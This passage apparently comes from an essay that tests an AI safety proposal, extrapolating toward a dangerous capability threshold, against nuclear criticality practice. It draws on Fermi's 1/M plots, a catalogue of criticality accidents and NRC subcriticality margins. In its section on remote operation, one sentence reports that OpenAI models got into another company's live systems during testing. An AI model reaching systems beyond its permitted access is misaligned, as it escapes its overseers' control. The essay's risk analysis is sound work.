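A straight-line estimate depends on the slope between two readings, and a small error in that slope shifts the estimate more when the readings are far from the critical point. Suppose a system's plot is exactly straight and reaches zero at layer 50. 1/M is 0.96 after 2 layers and 0.92 after 4. An error of up to 0.01 in the second reading can put the estimate anywhere from layer 40 to layer 66. After 42 and 44 layers, the true values are 0.16 and 0.12, and the same error gives a range of only 48 to 53.

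Fermi's corrected readings are a real example of this. The table below shows where straight lines through pairs of these readings reach zero.

| Layers at which the team took the readings | Corrected inverse readings | Layer at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 19 | 390 and 320 | 37 |
| 19 and 23 | 320 and 294 | 68 |
| 25 and 29 | 270 and 229 | 51 |
| 29 and 33 | 229 and 178 | 47 |
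| 45 and 47 | 70 and 52 | 53 |
| 47 and 51 | 52 and 25 | 55 |
| 51 and 54 | 25 and 9.5 | 56 |

The first two estimates differ by 31 layers and the last two by one. All the estimates in the table after the second pair are at or below the eventual answer, so the curve was bending in the safe direction.

Hutchinson and colleagues found the same pattern in the experiments done at Los Alamos in 1944 and 1945, when physicists measured larger and larger assemblies as material arrived. Estimates from the largest assemblies agreed better with each other and with modern calculations than those from the smallest, which varied widely. Measurement error caused some of this variation, and uncertainties at low neutron multiplication are often large even today.

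The best estimate from the old data, based on the two measurements nearest to critical, is still nearly 10% above the modern value, though the stated uncertainty was only about 5%. Overestimating is the unsafe error. Some of the gap may come from incomplete records and corrections for the condition of the material, rather than from the extrapolation. Either way, the calculated uncertainty was too small, which is one reason engineers add their own margin.

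This is a serious difficulty for the AI proposal. A developer would want to experiment on models far below the dangerous level, but in the nuclear case, readings taken that far below the threshold give the least information about where it is. Fermi could tolerate poor estimates at layer 19 because he planned to take many more readings as he added layers.

### Why the extrapolation works

The method depends first on a single quantity, k, determining whether a chain reaction sustains itself. The amount of fuel, its arrangement and its surroundings matter only through their effect on k. Fermi could therefore plot his measurements against the number of layers, and Zsolnay's students can plot theirs against the position of a control rod, with zero marking the critical point on both graphs.

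Physicists also knew the critical value before they had anything to measure. *Three questions about the sustained nuclear chain reaction* (Anderson, 1973) quotes the physicist Leo Szilard's recollection of working out in London in 1933 that a large enough mass of an element could sustain a chain reaction if the element emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Fission in uranium was discovered five years later. When Fermi's group began measuring k in 1941, they knew that it had to exceed 1 but not whether they could build an arrangement in which it did.

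The readings locate the critical point only because theory identifies it as the point where they reach zero. In the layer example, the line through 0.6 and 0.3 reaches 0.2 at layer 33, 0.1 at layer 37 and zero at layer 40. Without the theory, an experimenter could not tell from the line which of these layers is critical. An AI developer who plots pretraining loss may get an equally smooth line, but needs some other way to find the loss at which a model becomes dangerous.

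Theory also justifies extending the line beyond the last reading. The relation 1/M = 1 − k comes from counting neutrons over successive generations, so it doesn't depend on a pattern in past experiments continuing to hold. It gives no reason to expect a sudden change at, say, k = 0.95. If a reading departs from the expected curve, the engineer has a short list of likely causes, such as a moved detector or an unusually effective piece of fuel. Anderson said in his interview that the daily measurements on the pile always went as the team expected, and that experiments are very rarely understood so completely.

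The theory still left some safety questions open when Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago project, had to decide whether to allow the experiment in the middle of a city. As Anderson quotes him, he could not see how a true nuclear explosion could occur, but he worried that "some new, unforeseen development might appear" at power levels far above any handled before. The inverse multiplication plot could show him where the reaction would become self-sustaining, but not what might happen afterwards.

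## What criticality accidents show

Criticality experimenters had a sound theory, a plot that could give warning of danger and rules for using it, but they still had accidents. McLaughlin and colleagues describe 38 reactor and experiment accidents, which killed 12 people, and 22 process plant accidents, which killed 9. In 33 of the 38, people were investigating the properties of the assembly itself.

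Plant staff rely on limits that other people have worked out, and they try never to bring material near the critical point. Most are not experts in the physics, and they may work within arm's reach of the equipment. Critical experimenters usually are experts, and they deliberately bring a system close to critical or past it, normally by remote control or behind shielding. The experimenters are the closer parallel to an AI developer training a series of models, because they are looking for the threshold.

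Most excursions limit themselves because the fuel heats up and expands, or the liquid around it boils or fills with bubbles, which lowers k. How fast an excursion develops depends on how far k has risen above 1. Most neutrons appear at the moment of fission, but a small share emerge seconds later. Just above k = 1, the reaction can grow only as fast as these late neutrons allow, which is why the reaction in Fermi's pile took two minutes to double. At a point called prompt critical, where k is still less than 1% above 1, the immediate neutrons can sustain the reaction without the late ones. Beyond that point, the power can rise and fall in less than a thousandth of a second, too fast for anyone to react.

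### Warnings that nobody read

On 18 April 1952, a team at Los Alamos was studying an assembly of metal plates. They had already measured its multiplication (M) at two sizes, one plate apart. Two people independently did the calculation for one more plate, and both got it wrong. The operating rules required the team to plot the data, but nobody had. A graph of 1/M against the number of plates clearly shows that the next assembly was unsafe. It became supercritical as the machine brought its two halves together, and the automatic shutdown system then separated them. The team was operating the machine remotely, so nobody received any radiation.

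Two people who do a calculation independently can still make the same mistake if they use the same method. The graph would have been a different kind of check, and the team already had the data for it.

Other experimenters took steps that were too large or too quick. At Oak Ridge in November 1961, a team added material in increments. Every earlier version stayed subcritical when fully assembled, but the last became supercritical while the lift was still bringing its two parts together. At Hanford in 1951, experimenters withdrew a safety rod in steps but left too little time between steps for the neutron population to settle.

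Instruments can also fail in a way that looks like safety. In October 1958, researchers at Vinca in Yugoslavia raised the liquid in a tank step by step to bring an assembly to a high but still subcritical multiplication. After the last step, two detectors rose and levelled off, as they had before. Fermi had used this levelling off to tell a subcritical pile from a supercritical one. A third detector behaved erratically, so the researchers disconnected it. The other two had levelled off because they had reached their highest possible reading, and the power was still climbing. Five to eight minutes later, one of the experimenters smelled ozone and realised what was happening. Six people received radiation doses of between 205 and 433 rem, and one of them died. Without treatment, about 400 to 500 rem kills half the people who receive it.

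A saturated AI benchmark can mislead people in the same way.

A month after Vinca, an instrument on a prototype aircraft reactor in Idaho showed the power falling when it was actually rising. This was a side effect of a circuit that engineers had added to reduce electrical noise in the controls. The automatic controller responded by withdrawing the control rods further, and continued for about 20 seconds. The reactor then shut itself down, probably because the heat had melted the wires of its temperature sensors. Some of the fuel in every element had melted. McLaughlin and colleagues think this is the only accident caused solely by instrumentation.

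### Systems that differed from the one measured

A team at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory followed the stepwise method properly on 26 March 1963. They raised the central part of an assembly into the outer part in stages and measured the multiplication at each stage. The first seven measurements went well, and the eighth assembly looked normal until the system suddenly became highly supercritical. The operators heard an explosive sound and a few seconds later saw metal melting and burning.

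Investigators think the central part was slightly off centre, so that it caught and lifted one or more of the outer rings as it rose, and that the rings dropped into place after the eighth step. If so, the earlier readings could have been accurate but misleading, because they were taken while the assembly was slightly misaligned. The assembly stood in a heavily shielded vault, and nobody received more than 0.12 rem.

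In September 1968, a reactor at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland produced a burst of neutrons more than three times the planned size, and the inside of its core reached the melting point of the fuel. The reactor was designed to produce short bursts when a rod moved into it. The operators thought they understood the rod's starting and final positions, but nobody had noticed that in one configuration under test, k was highest while the rod was still moving between them. On earlier runs, apparently no stray neutron had started a chain reaction before the rod reached its final position, but on this run one did. The earlier runs had succeeded partly by luck, and the operators could not tell this from the results.

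The accident that most resembles applying a result from an old AI architecture to a new one happened at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow in February 1971. Researchers were comparing two materials for the layer around a reactor core. In the first core, switching from one material to the other raised the reactivity, a measure of how far k is from 1, by only 0.8%. They then built a second core with a different fuel arrangement and left the new material around it. The calculations for the second core assumed the old material, but the supervisor judged from the first core that this would make little difference and didn't ask for new calculations. The new material raised the second core's reactivity by about 10%. The material at the edge probably mattered much more in the second core because that core was designed to spread neutrons more evenly across its width.

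The next morning, the supervisor started pumping water into the tank without waiting for the control operator or the supervising physicist. The core had no neutron source to make the multiplication measurable, and nobody plotted 1/M. The core became supercritical and boiled water out of the tank, the tank refilled, and the cycle repeated about fifty times. Steam and radiation kept the staff away from the controls. The pump stopped only when the electricity was cut off at the substation, after five to seven minutes. The supervisor and a visiting scientist each received about 1,500 rem to their feet.

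The second core was new, but the supervisor relied on a measurement of the same change in a closely related system. An AI developer moving to a new architecture may have only that kind of measurement. The supervisor could also have measured the second core directly by plotting 1/M as the water rose.

### The rule on unmeasured systems

On the evening of Friday 5 April 1968, two specialists at Chelyabinsk-70, a Soviet weapons laboratory, stayed on to build a second assembly. It was the same as the one they had completed that day, except that an added component filled a cavity at the centre. The senior specialist expected the component to have little effect, and they went ahead despite an explicit rule against this sort of reasoning. He used a hand-held controller to lower the upper half of the outer shell while his junior colleague stood beside the assembly and guided the shell with both hands.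 Just before the shell reached the core, the system went above prompt critical. The junior specialist died three days later and the senior specialist after 54 days.

The senior specialist's misjudgment was only one of several failures that evening. The investigators found that the primary cause was the position of the lower half of the shell, which the two men had left too close to the core after the daytime assembly. The men had also switched off the instrument that would have warned them of rising multiplication, and had not switched it back on. Both had theatre tickets for that evening, and they were working without the third specialist in the control room and the radiation safety officer that the rules required.

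They had disregarded the rule "Every unmeasured system is assumed to be critical." Under this rule, anyone treating a system as subcritical must show that it is, and changing even one component makes the system unmeasured. The senior specialist had written the evening's procedure himself, and his long experience seems to have made the rule feel unnecessary.

An AI developer who adopted the rule would treat every new architecture as dangerous until measurements showed otherwise. But the developer has to build a model before measuring it, and has no theory like Fermi's to guarantee that the first small one is safe.

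An experimenter can also work with an unmeasured system without knowing it. On 17 June 1997, an expert at Sarov, another weapons laboratory, tried to recreate an assembly from a successful 1972 experiment. He took the dimensions from the original logbook but copied one digit wrongly, so he built the lower half with too thick an outer layer. He was working alone and hadn't completed the required paperwork. As he was placing an upper piece by hand, it dropped onto the assembly and the system went above prompt critical. He saw a flash, left the room, shut the safety door and reported the accident, but died within three days.

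The automatic safety system lowered the table, but the whole assembly was on it, so this had no effect on k. After the first burst, the chain reaction settled at a steady power and continued for six and a half days, until a team removed most of the assembly by remote control.

### Shutdowns that added reactivity

At Los Alamos on 1 February 1951, experimenters had just measured how close two pieces of nuclear material could come in a tank of water. The multiplication was 65.5, which puts k at about 0.985. When they triggered the shutdown, its fastest part began to lift one piece out of the water. This piece had been sitting slightly lower than the other, so the two came level as it rose. Its rapid movement through the water also pulled them closer together. The two effects made the system prompt critical. The experimenters were at a safe distance, and the area was back in use two days later.

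Two later accidents followed the same pattern. At Oak Ridge in 1956, operators saw the power rising too fast in a shallow tank of solution and dropped a neutron-absorbing sheet into it. Investigators think the falling sheet set off waves that briefly heaped the liquid into a more reactive shape. At the Kurchatov Institute in May 1971, four people had gone in to look at the assembly after an experiment when the supervisor ordered the water drained quickly, rather than slowly as in earlier experiments. The rush of water bent the plate under the fuel rods, and the rods fell into a fan shape with a much more reactive spacing. The accident killed two people.

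All three shutdowns started from a system that was subcritical or just past the critical point. An inverse multiplication plot covers one path to that point. Going back along that path should be safe, but a shutdown may take a different one that nobody has measured.

### A correct prediction and an unexpected explosion

An unforeseen development like the one Compton had worried about happened in Idaho on 5 November 1962, even though the nuclear prediction was nearly exact.

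The experimenters were studying how a small water-cooled reactor behaves when its power surges. They described each surge by its period, the time in which power grows by a factor of about 2.7. Surges with periods above 8 milliseconds had caused only minor distortion of the fuel, but a similar reactor had exploded in 1954 at 2.6 milliseconds. To study the transition between these outcomes, they shortened the period gradually. At 5.0 and 4.6 milliseconds they saw some distortion and limited melting, which seemed to continue the earlier trend. They had no sign that further extrapolation would fail.

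At 3.2 milliseconds the nuclear burst went almost exactly as predicted. About 15 milliseconds after it ended, a violent pressure surge destroyed the core. Molten fuel had probably heated the water so fast that the water turned explosively to steam. The team had extrapolated the nuclear behaviour correctly, but the explosion depended on how molten fuel mixes with water, which the nuclear measurements didn't cover.

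The corresponding mistake in AI would be to predict a new model's pretraining loss correctly but be surprised by what the model can do. The Idaho team had at least known since 1954 that an explosion was possible at some point, and nobody was hurt.

### Working by hand and working at a distance

The first two deaths happened at Los Alamos and involved the same plutonium core. On 21 August 1945, an experimenter was stacking bricks around it by hand. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the core, so each one raised k. As he moved the last brick into place, he saw from the neutron counters that it would make the system supercritical. He began to pull it back, but it slipped and fell onto the assembly. He pushed it off and took the stack apart. By then he had received about 510 rem, and he died 28 days later.

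He had read the warning correctly and acted on it. The method had located the critical point, but he was still safe only if he didn't drop the brick.

Nine months later, another experimenter was demonstrating a similar assembly. He was lowering the last part of a shell around the core with one hand, while one edge of it rested on the tip of a screwdriver. The system became supercritical. All eight people in the room received substantial doses, from about 37 to 2,100 rem, and the experimenter died nine days later.

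Los Alamos later ran its critical experiments from a quarter of a mile away. Hugh Paxton, who worked there in the early decades, recalls in the foreword to the review that the person at the controls during the first remote accident exclaimed "a disaster!" Neither that accident nor the remote ones that followed harmed anyone. In February 1957, a reactor called Lady Godiva produced about 12 times its normal burst because a large object that staff had placed next to it for irradiation reflected more neutrons than they had allowed for. The reactor was beyond repair. The burst had about 40 times as many fissions as the fatal accident of 1946, but none of the operators received a significant dose.

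Someone was close to the assembly in all eight fatal accidents in experiments and reactors. Remote control didn't always prevent this, because people still had to do some tasks by hand. At Chelyabinsk-70, the machine had no way to lower the upper shell remotely. At Sarov, the machine could bring the two halves of an assembly together remotely, but people built each half by hand.

People crossed the threshold repeatedly, often unintentionally, and most of them survived because they had arranged to be at a distance. This record therefore doesn't support the idea that experiments below a threshold are safe because they stay below it. Distance protects people because radiation weakens as it spreads and shielding absorbs it. It offers less protection against an AI system with a network connection. For example, OpenAI models got into another company's live systems during testing.

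### Three accidents in process plants

Of the 22 plant accidents, 21 involved liquids. Liquids leak, mix and take the shape of their container. A solution can stay subcritical in a tall, thin vessel because so many neutrons escape through the sides, but the same solution may be supercritical in a wide tank.

A plant at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, recovered uranium from scrap. Workers washed traces of uranium out of used solvent by shaking it in small bottles, which was tedious. On 16 July 1964, a supervisor allowed an operator to use a larger mixing tank instead, as long as the solvent contained very little uranium. The regulator had not approved washing the solvent by any method.

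The following week, staff cleaning a faulty evaporator found a plug of uranium crystals in a pipe. They dissolved it and put the concentrated solution into labelled bottles of the same kind used for the weak solvent. On 24 July, an operator asked whether he needed to wash any solvent, and his supervisor said no. He went ahead anyway, perhaps because he wanted an empty bottle. He carried a bottle of the concentrated solution upstairs and poured it into the tank. There was a flash, and solution splashed onto the ceiling, the walls and the operator, who died 49 hours later.

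An hour and a half after the accident, the plant superintendent went in to drain the tank and switched off its stirrer. When the liquid stopped swirling, it settled into a more reactive shape, which caused a second excursion. Neither he nor the supervisor with him noticed, because the alarm was still sounding from the first. The second excursion was discovered only when their doses were found to be far too high for the work they had described.

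At the Siberian Chemical Combine in January 1963, the limit on uranium in each vessel depended on a laboratory analysis of the material going in. The laboratory could report its result as a fraction by weight or in grams per kilogram. A supervisor confused the two and recorded a tenth of the true figure. Later in the shift, an operator telephoned the laboratory for a measurement of the dissolved material, which would normally have exposed the mistake. The laboratory gave him the result for a different vessel, which happened to hold a solution ten times weaker, so the figure matched what he expected. The next shift supervisor believed the solution was weak and used it to dissolve another batch with the same error. Nine excursions followed over about ten hours, though nobody received a serious dose.

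A similar thing happened at the Mayak plant in 1965, when an operator telephoned for the result on batch 1726 and was given the one for batch 1826. The true uranium content was about 138 times higher than the result he was given. A safety margin of a few percent in k does not protect against errors of this size.

The most recent accident on the list took place at Tokaimura in Japan on 30 September 1999. Three workers at the company JCO were preparing a uranium solution for an experimental reactor. Their licence required them to store the solution in narrow columns. These were awkward to empty because the drain was close to the floor, so the workers poured the solution into a wide precipitation tank instead. They poured four batches on the first day and two more the next morning without incident. The radiation alarms sounded as they finished pouring the seventh.

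The excursion continued for nearly twenty hours, until teams drained the water from a cooling jacket around the tank. JCO had no equipment for dealing with a criticality accident, because its licence agreement stated that such an accident was not credible. Two of the three workers died, one after 82 days and the other after 210. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*, 119 people received more than 1 millisievert, but only the three workers' doses exceeded the permitted limits.

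A US delegation that visited Japan soon afterwards found similarities with the 21 earlier plant accidents, according to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. The plant rarely handled this material, the workers had no training in the basics of criticality, managers seemed to supervise too little and inspectors seldom visited. The six uneventful batches were probably misleading too, because a tank just below the critical point looks the same as one far below it to anyone who hasn't measured k.

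### The theory held and the practice failed

McLaughlin and colleagues found that each of the 22 plant accidents had several causes. This is unsurprising, since engineers try to design processes so that no single failure can cause an accident (a principle called double contingency). In every accident, the human element was dominant, and managers and regulators also bore some responsibility. Equipment failure was at most a minor factor.

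None of the 22 accidents was attributed to a faulty calculation by the criticality analyst, and no new physics was found in any of them. Enough was known about 21 of the accidents to check whether the reported conditions should have been critical according to existing data, and 18 agreed with known critical conditions. The other three seemed to have too little material to go critical, but neutrons reflected from the surroundings could explain two of them, and uncertainty about the amount of material could explain the third. The reconstructions were rough because the original accounts left out so much detail, so they would have revealed a large error in the theory but not a small one.

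The accidents during experiments were somewhat different. The Los Alamos accident of April 1952 involved a faulty calculation, and at Chelyabinsk-70 and in the February 1971 accident at the Kurchatov Institute, experts relied on judgment where they should have calculated or measured. But the established method would have given the right answer in those cases too. The Idaho explosion is a partial exception, because the prediction was correct but incomplete.

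A threshold method can be reliable for decades, across very different equipment and in several countries, if the theory behind it is right. But criticality engineers had the right theory and still had 60 accidents, because people miscopied numbers, skipped plots and trusted experience. AI developers are likely to make similar mistakes, and they don't have an equally good theory to explain afterwards what went wrong.

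The safety record improved. Around 1960, the United States and Russia each had about one plant accident a year. From the late 1960s, each had about one every ten years. Sixteen of the 22 accidents happened by the end of 1965, and the other six over the next 34 years. McLaughlin and colleagues credit safer vessel shapes, specialist criticality staff, published data and standards, and more attention from senior managers. Russian plants had replaced more than 95% of their unsafe vessels by 1968. According to *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), by the American Nuclear Society's NCSD Education Committee, the last accident in the United States was in 1978 and the last reported anywhere was in 1999. None seems to have been reported since.

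Much of this improvement came from studying accidents, which was possible because the accidents were small. McLaughlin and colleagues compare them to bench-top chemical explosions, and none of the 22 plant accidents had significant radiation consequences beyond the site. Developers worried about a model that could cause a catastrophe can't expect to refine their methods through a similar series of accidents.

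### What the record leaves out

The number of accidents doesn't give the risk per experiment, because nobody seems to have published the total number of experiments. A rough estimate is possible for the Rocky Flats Critical Mass Laboratory in Colorado, where Cold War Patriots' *Nuclear criticalities at DOE facilities* counts more than 1,700 experiments and McLaughlin and colleagues list no accident. If each experiment carried the same independent risk, that risk could still have been as high as about one in 570 (at 95% confidence). Lady Godiva had two accidents and well over 1,000 safe bursts. Careful experimenters could evidently work near the critical point many times without an accident, but these figures don't prove that the risk was negligible.

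The count also depends on people reporting what happened. Nineteen of the 60 accidents were in Russia, and none of those appeared in the previous edition of the review in 1989, although most had happened decades earlier. In June 1999, three months before Tokaimura, the Shika 1 power reactor in Japan had an unplanned criticality that lasted 15 minutes. World Nuclear News' *Shika 1 criticality rated at INES 2* reports that it came to light only after regulators ordered power companies to check their records in November 2006. (The review excludes large power reactors, so Shika 1 wouldn't have been on its list anyway.)

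Near misses are even harder to count. In August 2011, technicians at Los Alamos lined up several plutonium rods side by side to photograph them, hoping to impress their managers. According to Malone (2017), in *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll*, a few more rods nearby would have caused an accident. This happened at the laboratory that published the review, 66 years after its first death from a criticality accident.

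## How criticality engineers set safety margins

Before a fuel plant uses a piece of equipment, an analyst calculates k for it on a computer, both in normal operation and after credible mishaps. Every result must fall below a fixed limit, and US regulations require the limit to include "an approved margin of subcriticality for safety". Premise 4 of the AI proposal assumes that a developer could similarly set a margin large enough to cover the remaining error.

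### From benchmark experiments to a limit

The analyst starts by describing the planned system: its materials, its shape and the typical energy of its neutrons. The analyst then looks for laboratory experiments that resemble it and reached k = 1. Specialists call such an experiment a benchmark if reviewers have checked it and published enough detail for others to model it. NRC's *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods* (2025), a manual that Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote for the regulator, reports thousands of published critical experiments. Analysts now often use ten to several hundred of them to validate a code, which means checking its results against experiments.

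The analyst runs the code on every benchmark. Each one was critical, so the right answer is 1, to within the accuracy of the experiment. If the code gives 0.995, its error is -0.005. The bias is the average of these errors. A negative bias is the dangerous kind, because the code makes a critical system look slightly subcritical.

The code won't be wrong by the same amount every time, and its error on the planned system could be worse than the average. The analyst therefore subtracts an allowance for the uncertainty in the bias. After that comes the margin of subcriticality, which is for errors that nobody has identified. What remains is the upper subcritical limit (USL):

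USL = 1 + bias − uncertainty in the bias − margin of subcriticality

With a bias of −0.005, an uncertainty of 0.010 and a margin of 0.05, this gives

1 − 0.005 − 0.010 − 0.05 = 0.935

Most criticality codes simulate the random histories of many neutrons, so each calculated k has its own small statistical uncertainty. NRC's *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology* (2001) has the analyst add two standard deviations to k before comparing it with the limit. If the code gives 0.929 with a standard deviation of 0.002, the sum is 0.933 and the design passes. If the code gives 0.932 with the same standard deviation, the sum is 0.936 and the design fails, even though the best estimate of its true k is only 0.937.

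Suppose instead that the code came out 0.005 too high on the benchmarks. Correcting for this would raise the limit to 0.945, but the 2001 guide requires the analyst to treat a positive bias as zero, so the limit is 0.940. The American Nuclear Society's *Validation of Neutron Transport Methods for Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculations* (2017), the industry standard ANSI/ANS-8.24, does allow credit for a positive bias if the benchmarks closely match the planned system. NRC takes exception to this and may consider such credit case by case, if the company can show what causes the bias, because loosening the limit is risky when nobody knows why the correction is needed. The Oak Ridge manual points out that underestimating the size of a negative bias can also leave the limit too high.

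This procedure depends on knowing the true k of every benchmark, which experimenters established by bringing each system to the critical point or very close to it. The margin that keeps plants well below that point is therefore based on thousands of these experiments. An AI developer who wanted the same kind of evidence would need a collection of models known to be exactly at the dangerous level.

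### What the statistics cover

The 2001 guide works through an example with 25 experiments. The calculated values of k run from 0.985 to 1.013 and average 0.9998, so the bias is almost zero. The scatter around that average, as a standard deviation, is 0.0106. NRC multiplies it by a factor that depends on the number of experiments, which is 2.292 for 25:

0.9998 − 2.292 × 0.0106 = 0.9756 (allowing for rounding)

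The allowance for uncertainty is about 0.024, more than a hundred times the bias. The factor is large enough for the analyst to be 95% confident that the code would calculate a value above 0.9756 for at least 95% of comparable critical systems. With the same scatter but only 10 experiments, the factor would be 2.911 and the allowance 0.031. With 50 experiments, the allowance would be 0.022. The limit is therefore automatically lower when there are fewer experiments.

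That calculation assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. If they don't, the analyst can use the lowest result instead. The chance that at least one of n experiments falls in the worst 5% of the population is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This first passes 95% at n = 59. With 19 experiments the chance is only 62%, and the guide recommends subtracting a further 0.03.

An average can also hide a trend. In the guide's example, the code does worse on systems with more moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. A straight line through the results gives a bias of about −0.018 at the end of the range with the most moderator, so an analyst who used the overall average there would be badly misled about the bias. (The large allowance for scatter would cover most or all of the difference in this case.)

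The statistics also treat the experiments as independent, but many aren't. Experimenters often run a series of experiments with the same fuel and apparatus, so an error in the description of the fuel affects every result in the series. In the simplest textbook case, if every pair among 25 results has a correlation of 0.3, their average is only as precise as the average of about three independent results. The NRC acknowledges that analysts still lack a reliable way to measure such correlations, and that ignoring them makes the uncertainty look too small.

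Even without these problems, up to one in 20 critical systems could come out below 0.9756 and look subcritical. Subtracting another 0.05 lowers the limit to 0.926, about seven standard deviations below the average. If the errors followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, fewer than one critical system in a hundred billion would look acceptable. That is more protection than ordinary scatter requires, so the extra margin makes sense only as protection against errors that the scatter doesn't reveal.

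### Where the 0.05 comes from

The figure of 0.05 comes from past practice. NRC's *Notice of Availability of Interim Staff Guidance Documents For Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2006) contains FCSS-ISG-10, the guidance NRC reviewers use for plants that enrich uranium or make fuel. According to this guidance, reviewers had generally accepted 0.05 for typical plants handling low-enriched uranium without asking for a detailed justification. The guidance gives no derivation of the number. The industry's names for this margin include "administrative margin" and "arbitrary margin".

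In the example with a limit of 0.935, the margin below 1 is 0.065. Of this, 0.015 comes from experimental data and 0.05, or about three quarters, comes from convention. The 0.015 also involves some convention, since somebody chose the 95% confidence standard and an analyst judged which experiments were similar enough to count.

Under NRC guidance, reviewers should accept a margin of 0.05 for low-enriched uranium if the company has validated its code to the industry's standards, has enough similar benchmarks, and uses no new fissile materials, unusual moderators or absorbers, or relevant "technologies new to the industry". For highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the NRC gives no general figure and decides case by case. The usual margin is therefore for familiar systems, and a new AI architecture would not qualify because it would be a technology new to the industry.

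Companies have a commercial reason to want a margin below 0.05, because a larger margin reduces how much material they can store and process. The lowest margin the NRC will consider is 0.02, and this floor has a rough empirical basis. Physicists generally don't know the nuclear data to better than 1% or 2%, and programming errors found in criticality codes have changed k by about the same amount.

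To justify a figure between 0.02 and 0.05, a company can offer several kinds of evidence:

- cautious modelling that reliably overstates k, by an amount the company can count on for the life of the plant
- benchmarks nearly identical to the planned system
- a validation much more rigorous than the industry requires
- a system whose k responds unusually little to errors in the data
- evidence from outside the calculation, such as experiments or accepted handbooks
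- use of the smaller margin only for abnormal conditions that are already unlikely.

Cautious modelling is the easiest of these to quantify. An analyst might ignore some steel that absorbs neutrons and so overstate k by 0.03. With a margin of 0.05 on top, the real system's k is at least 0.08 below the value at which the analyst expects it to be critical. If the company later models the steel accurately and persuades the regulator to accept a margin of 0.02, that distance can shrink to 0.02. Companies moved towards more realistic models as computers improved, which is one reason the NRC wanted better justification for smaller margins.

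The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) won't accept a purely statistical justification for a safety margin. Some companies had calculated the limit by two statistical methods, only one of which included the chosen margin. They argued that if that method gave the lower limit, the margin must be large enough. The NRC replied that this comparison can show only that the margin covers the statistical uncertainties in the other method. Both methods could miss the same systematic error.

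In *Comparative Analysis of Standard and Advanced USL Methodologies for Nuclear Criticality Safety*, Seo, Abdel-Khalik and colleagues compare four ways of calculating the statistical part of the limit. They complain that the results are hard to interpret because analysts mix statistics with rules of thumb, and argue that adding an administrative margin removes the incentive to understand why the methods differ. They are probably right, but this supports better statistics, not a smaller margin, because a clearer account of the known errors would still leave the unknown ones.

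NRC's documents are not fully consistent about what the margin is for. In the 2001 guide, its size depends mainly on how strongly k responds to changes in the process and how well the plant can control those changes. The later FCSS-ISG-10 tells reviewers that the plant's ability to control the process is irrelevant to the margin, because the margin covers only errors in calculating k. The later position is more coherent, but the margin stayed at 0.05 for most plants. Reviewers have to use judgment, and NRC accepts that nobody can generally quantify the chance that a system calculated to be subcritical is actually critical.

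### The area of applicability

A bias measured on one kind of system may be wrong for another. The area of applicability is the range of systems similar enough to the benchmarks for the validated method to be trusted, and analysts define it by materials, geometry and neutron energy. The 2001 guide has a table of how far an experiment may differ from the planned system in each respect, with figures based on a consensus among experienced specialists. If the planned system lies outside the range of the experiments, the analyst has to extrapolate the trend and subtract an additional margin. If the extrapolation is more than 10%, more experiments are needed.

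Seo and colleagues explain why similarity matters so much. A code's error on a given system depends on the errors in its nuclear data and on how sensitive that system's k is to each of them. Suppose the code's library has two items of data, A and B, which are too low by 1% and 2%. In the benchmark, k rises by 0.005 for every 1% increase in A and doesn't depend on B. In the planned system, k depends on A in the same way and also rises by 0.004 for every 1% increase in B. The code is then 0.005 too low on the benchmark but 0.013 too low on the planned system:

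0.005 + 2 × 0.004 = 0.013

Repeating the benchmark a hundred times would measure the 0.005 very precisely but give no information about the other 0.008. Real codes use far more pieces of data than there are experiments to test them, so some combinations of errors always go untested.

Analysts can now calculate a similarity index, c_k, which approaches 1 when errors in the nuclear data would affect two systems in the same way. The NRC tentatively treats 0.95 as a very high degree of similarity and doesn't accept anything below 0.90 as a high degree. The index depends on estimates of how uncertain the nuclear data are, so a score can change when those estimates are revised, even if the systems themselves haven't. The Oak Ridge manual describes a set of uranium-plutonium experiments that analysts hoped to use for spent fuel. In early assessments, a few scored above 0.8, the usual minimum for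 even marginal similarity. After one revision of the uncertainty estimates, none scored above 0.8 for the spent-fuel system that analysts examined, but a later set of estimates indicated that some were applicable after all.

A wide range of benchmarks can give a worse estimate of bias than a narrow one. An NRC manual gives an example that combines experiments on metal with experiments on solutions. The average bias is −0.0013 for the whole collection but −0.0038 for the solutions alone, so including the metals hides about two thirds of the bias that matters for a solution. The manual then tests the collection on a solution made with heavy water. This system's neutron energy falls between those of the two groups, so an analyst might think the collection covered it well. The trend line predicts a bias of −0.002, but the true bias is −0.0125. An error of about 0.010 would use up a fifth of a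 0.05 margin or half of a 0.02 margin.

That system was within the tested range on the only measure the analyst plotted, but outside it on another measure that turned out to matter. A developer who compared a new AI architecture with older models only by size or training compute could miss a similar difference.

### When benchmarks are scarce

The best benchmark would be a critical experiment built to imitate the planned system. Oak Ridge did this when it designed its High Flux Isotope Reactor, but few people do it today. For most new systems, analysts have to use whatever experiments already exist.

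In 1998, NRC staff raised a formal safety issue, NMSS-0007, because there were too few benchmarks for uranium enriched beyond the usual level for power reactors. NRC's *Criticality Benchmarks Greater than 5% Enrichment* describes how Oak Ridge then developed the similarity analysis and applied it to this gap. For simple systems with plenty of moderator, benchmarks at the usual enrichment also applied at a little over twice that enrichment. For systems with very little moderator, experiments with more moderator did not help, and some processes might have no applicable benchmarks. In such cases, designers could use the sensitivity results to choose a suitably larger margin.

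The NRC closed the issue in 2007, after issuing FCSS-ISG-10. By then it had better ways to judge how closely existing experiments resembled a new system and to set a margin. Some needed experiments were still unavailable, though, and the NRC noted that companies asking for smaller margins might have to supply more experimental data. A margin can replace some data because the physics is understood well enough for analysts to calculate which nuclear data matter to the new system and roughly how wrong each value could be.

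The limit in the 2025 manual includes a separate term for known gaps of this kind, so that analysts don't have to use up the margin for unknown errors. If a material in the planned system is missing from the benchmarks, the analyst can look for experiments that test that material specifically, even if they are otherwise unlike the planned system. The analyst can also vary the model's composition in small steps to check that k changes smoothly across the untested range. But the NRC warns that no additional margin can compensate for a poorly characterised system or an inaccurate calculation.

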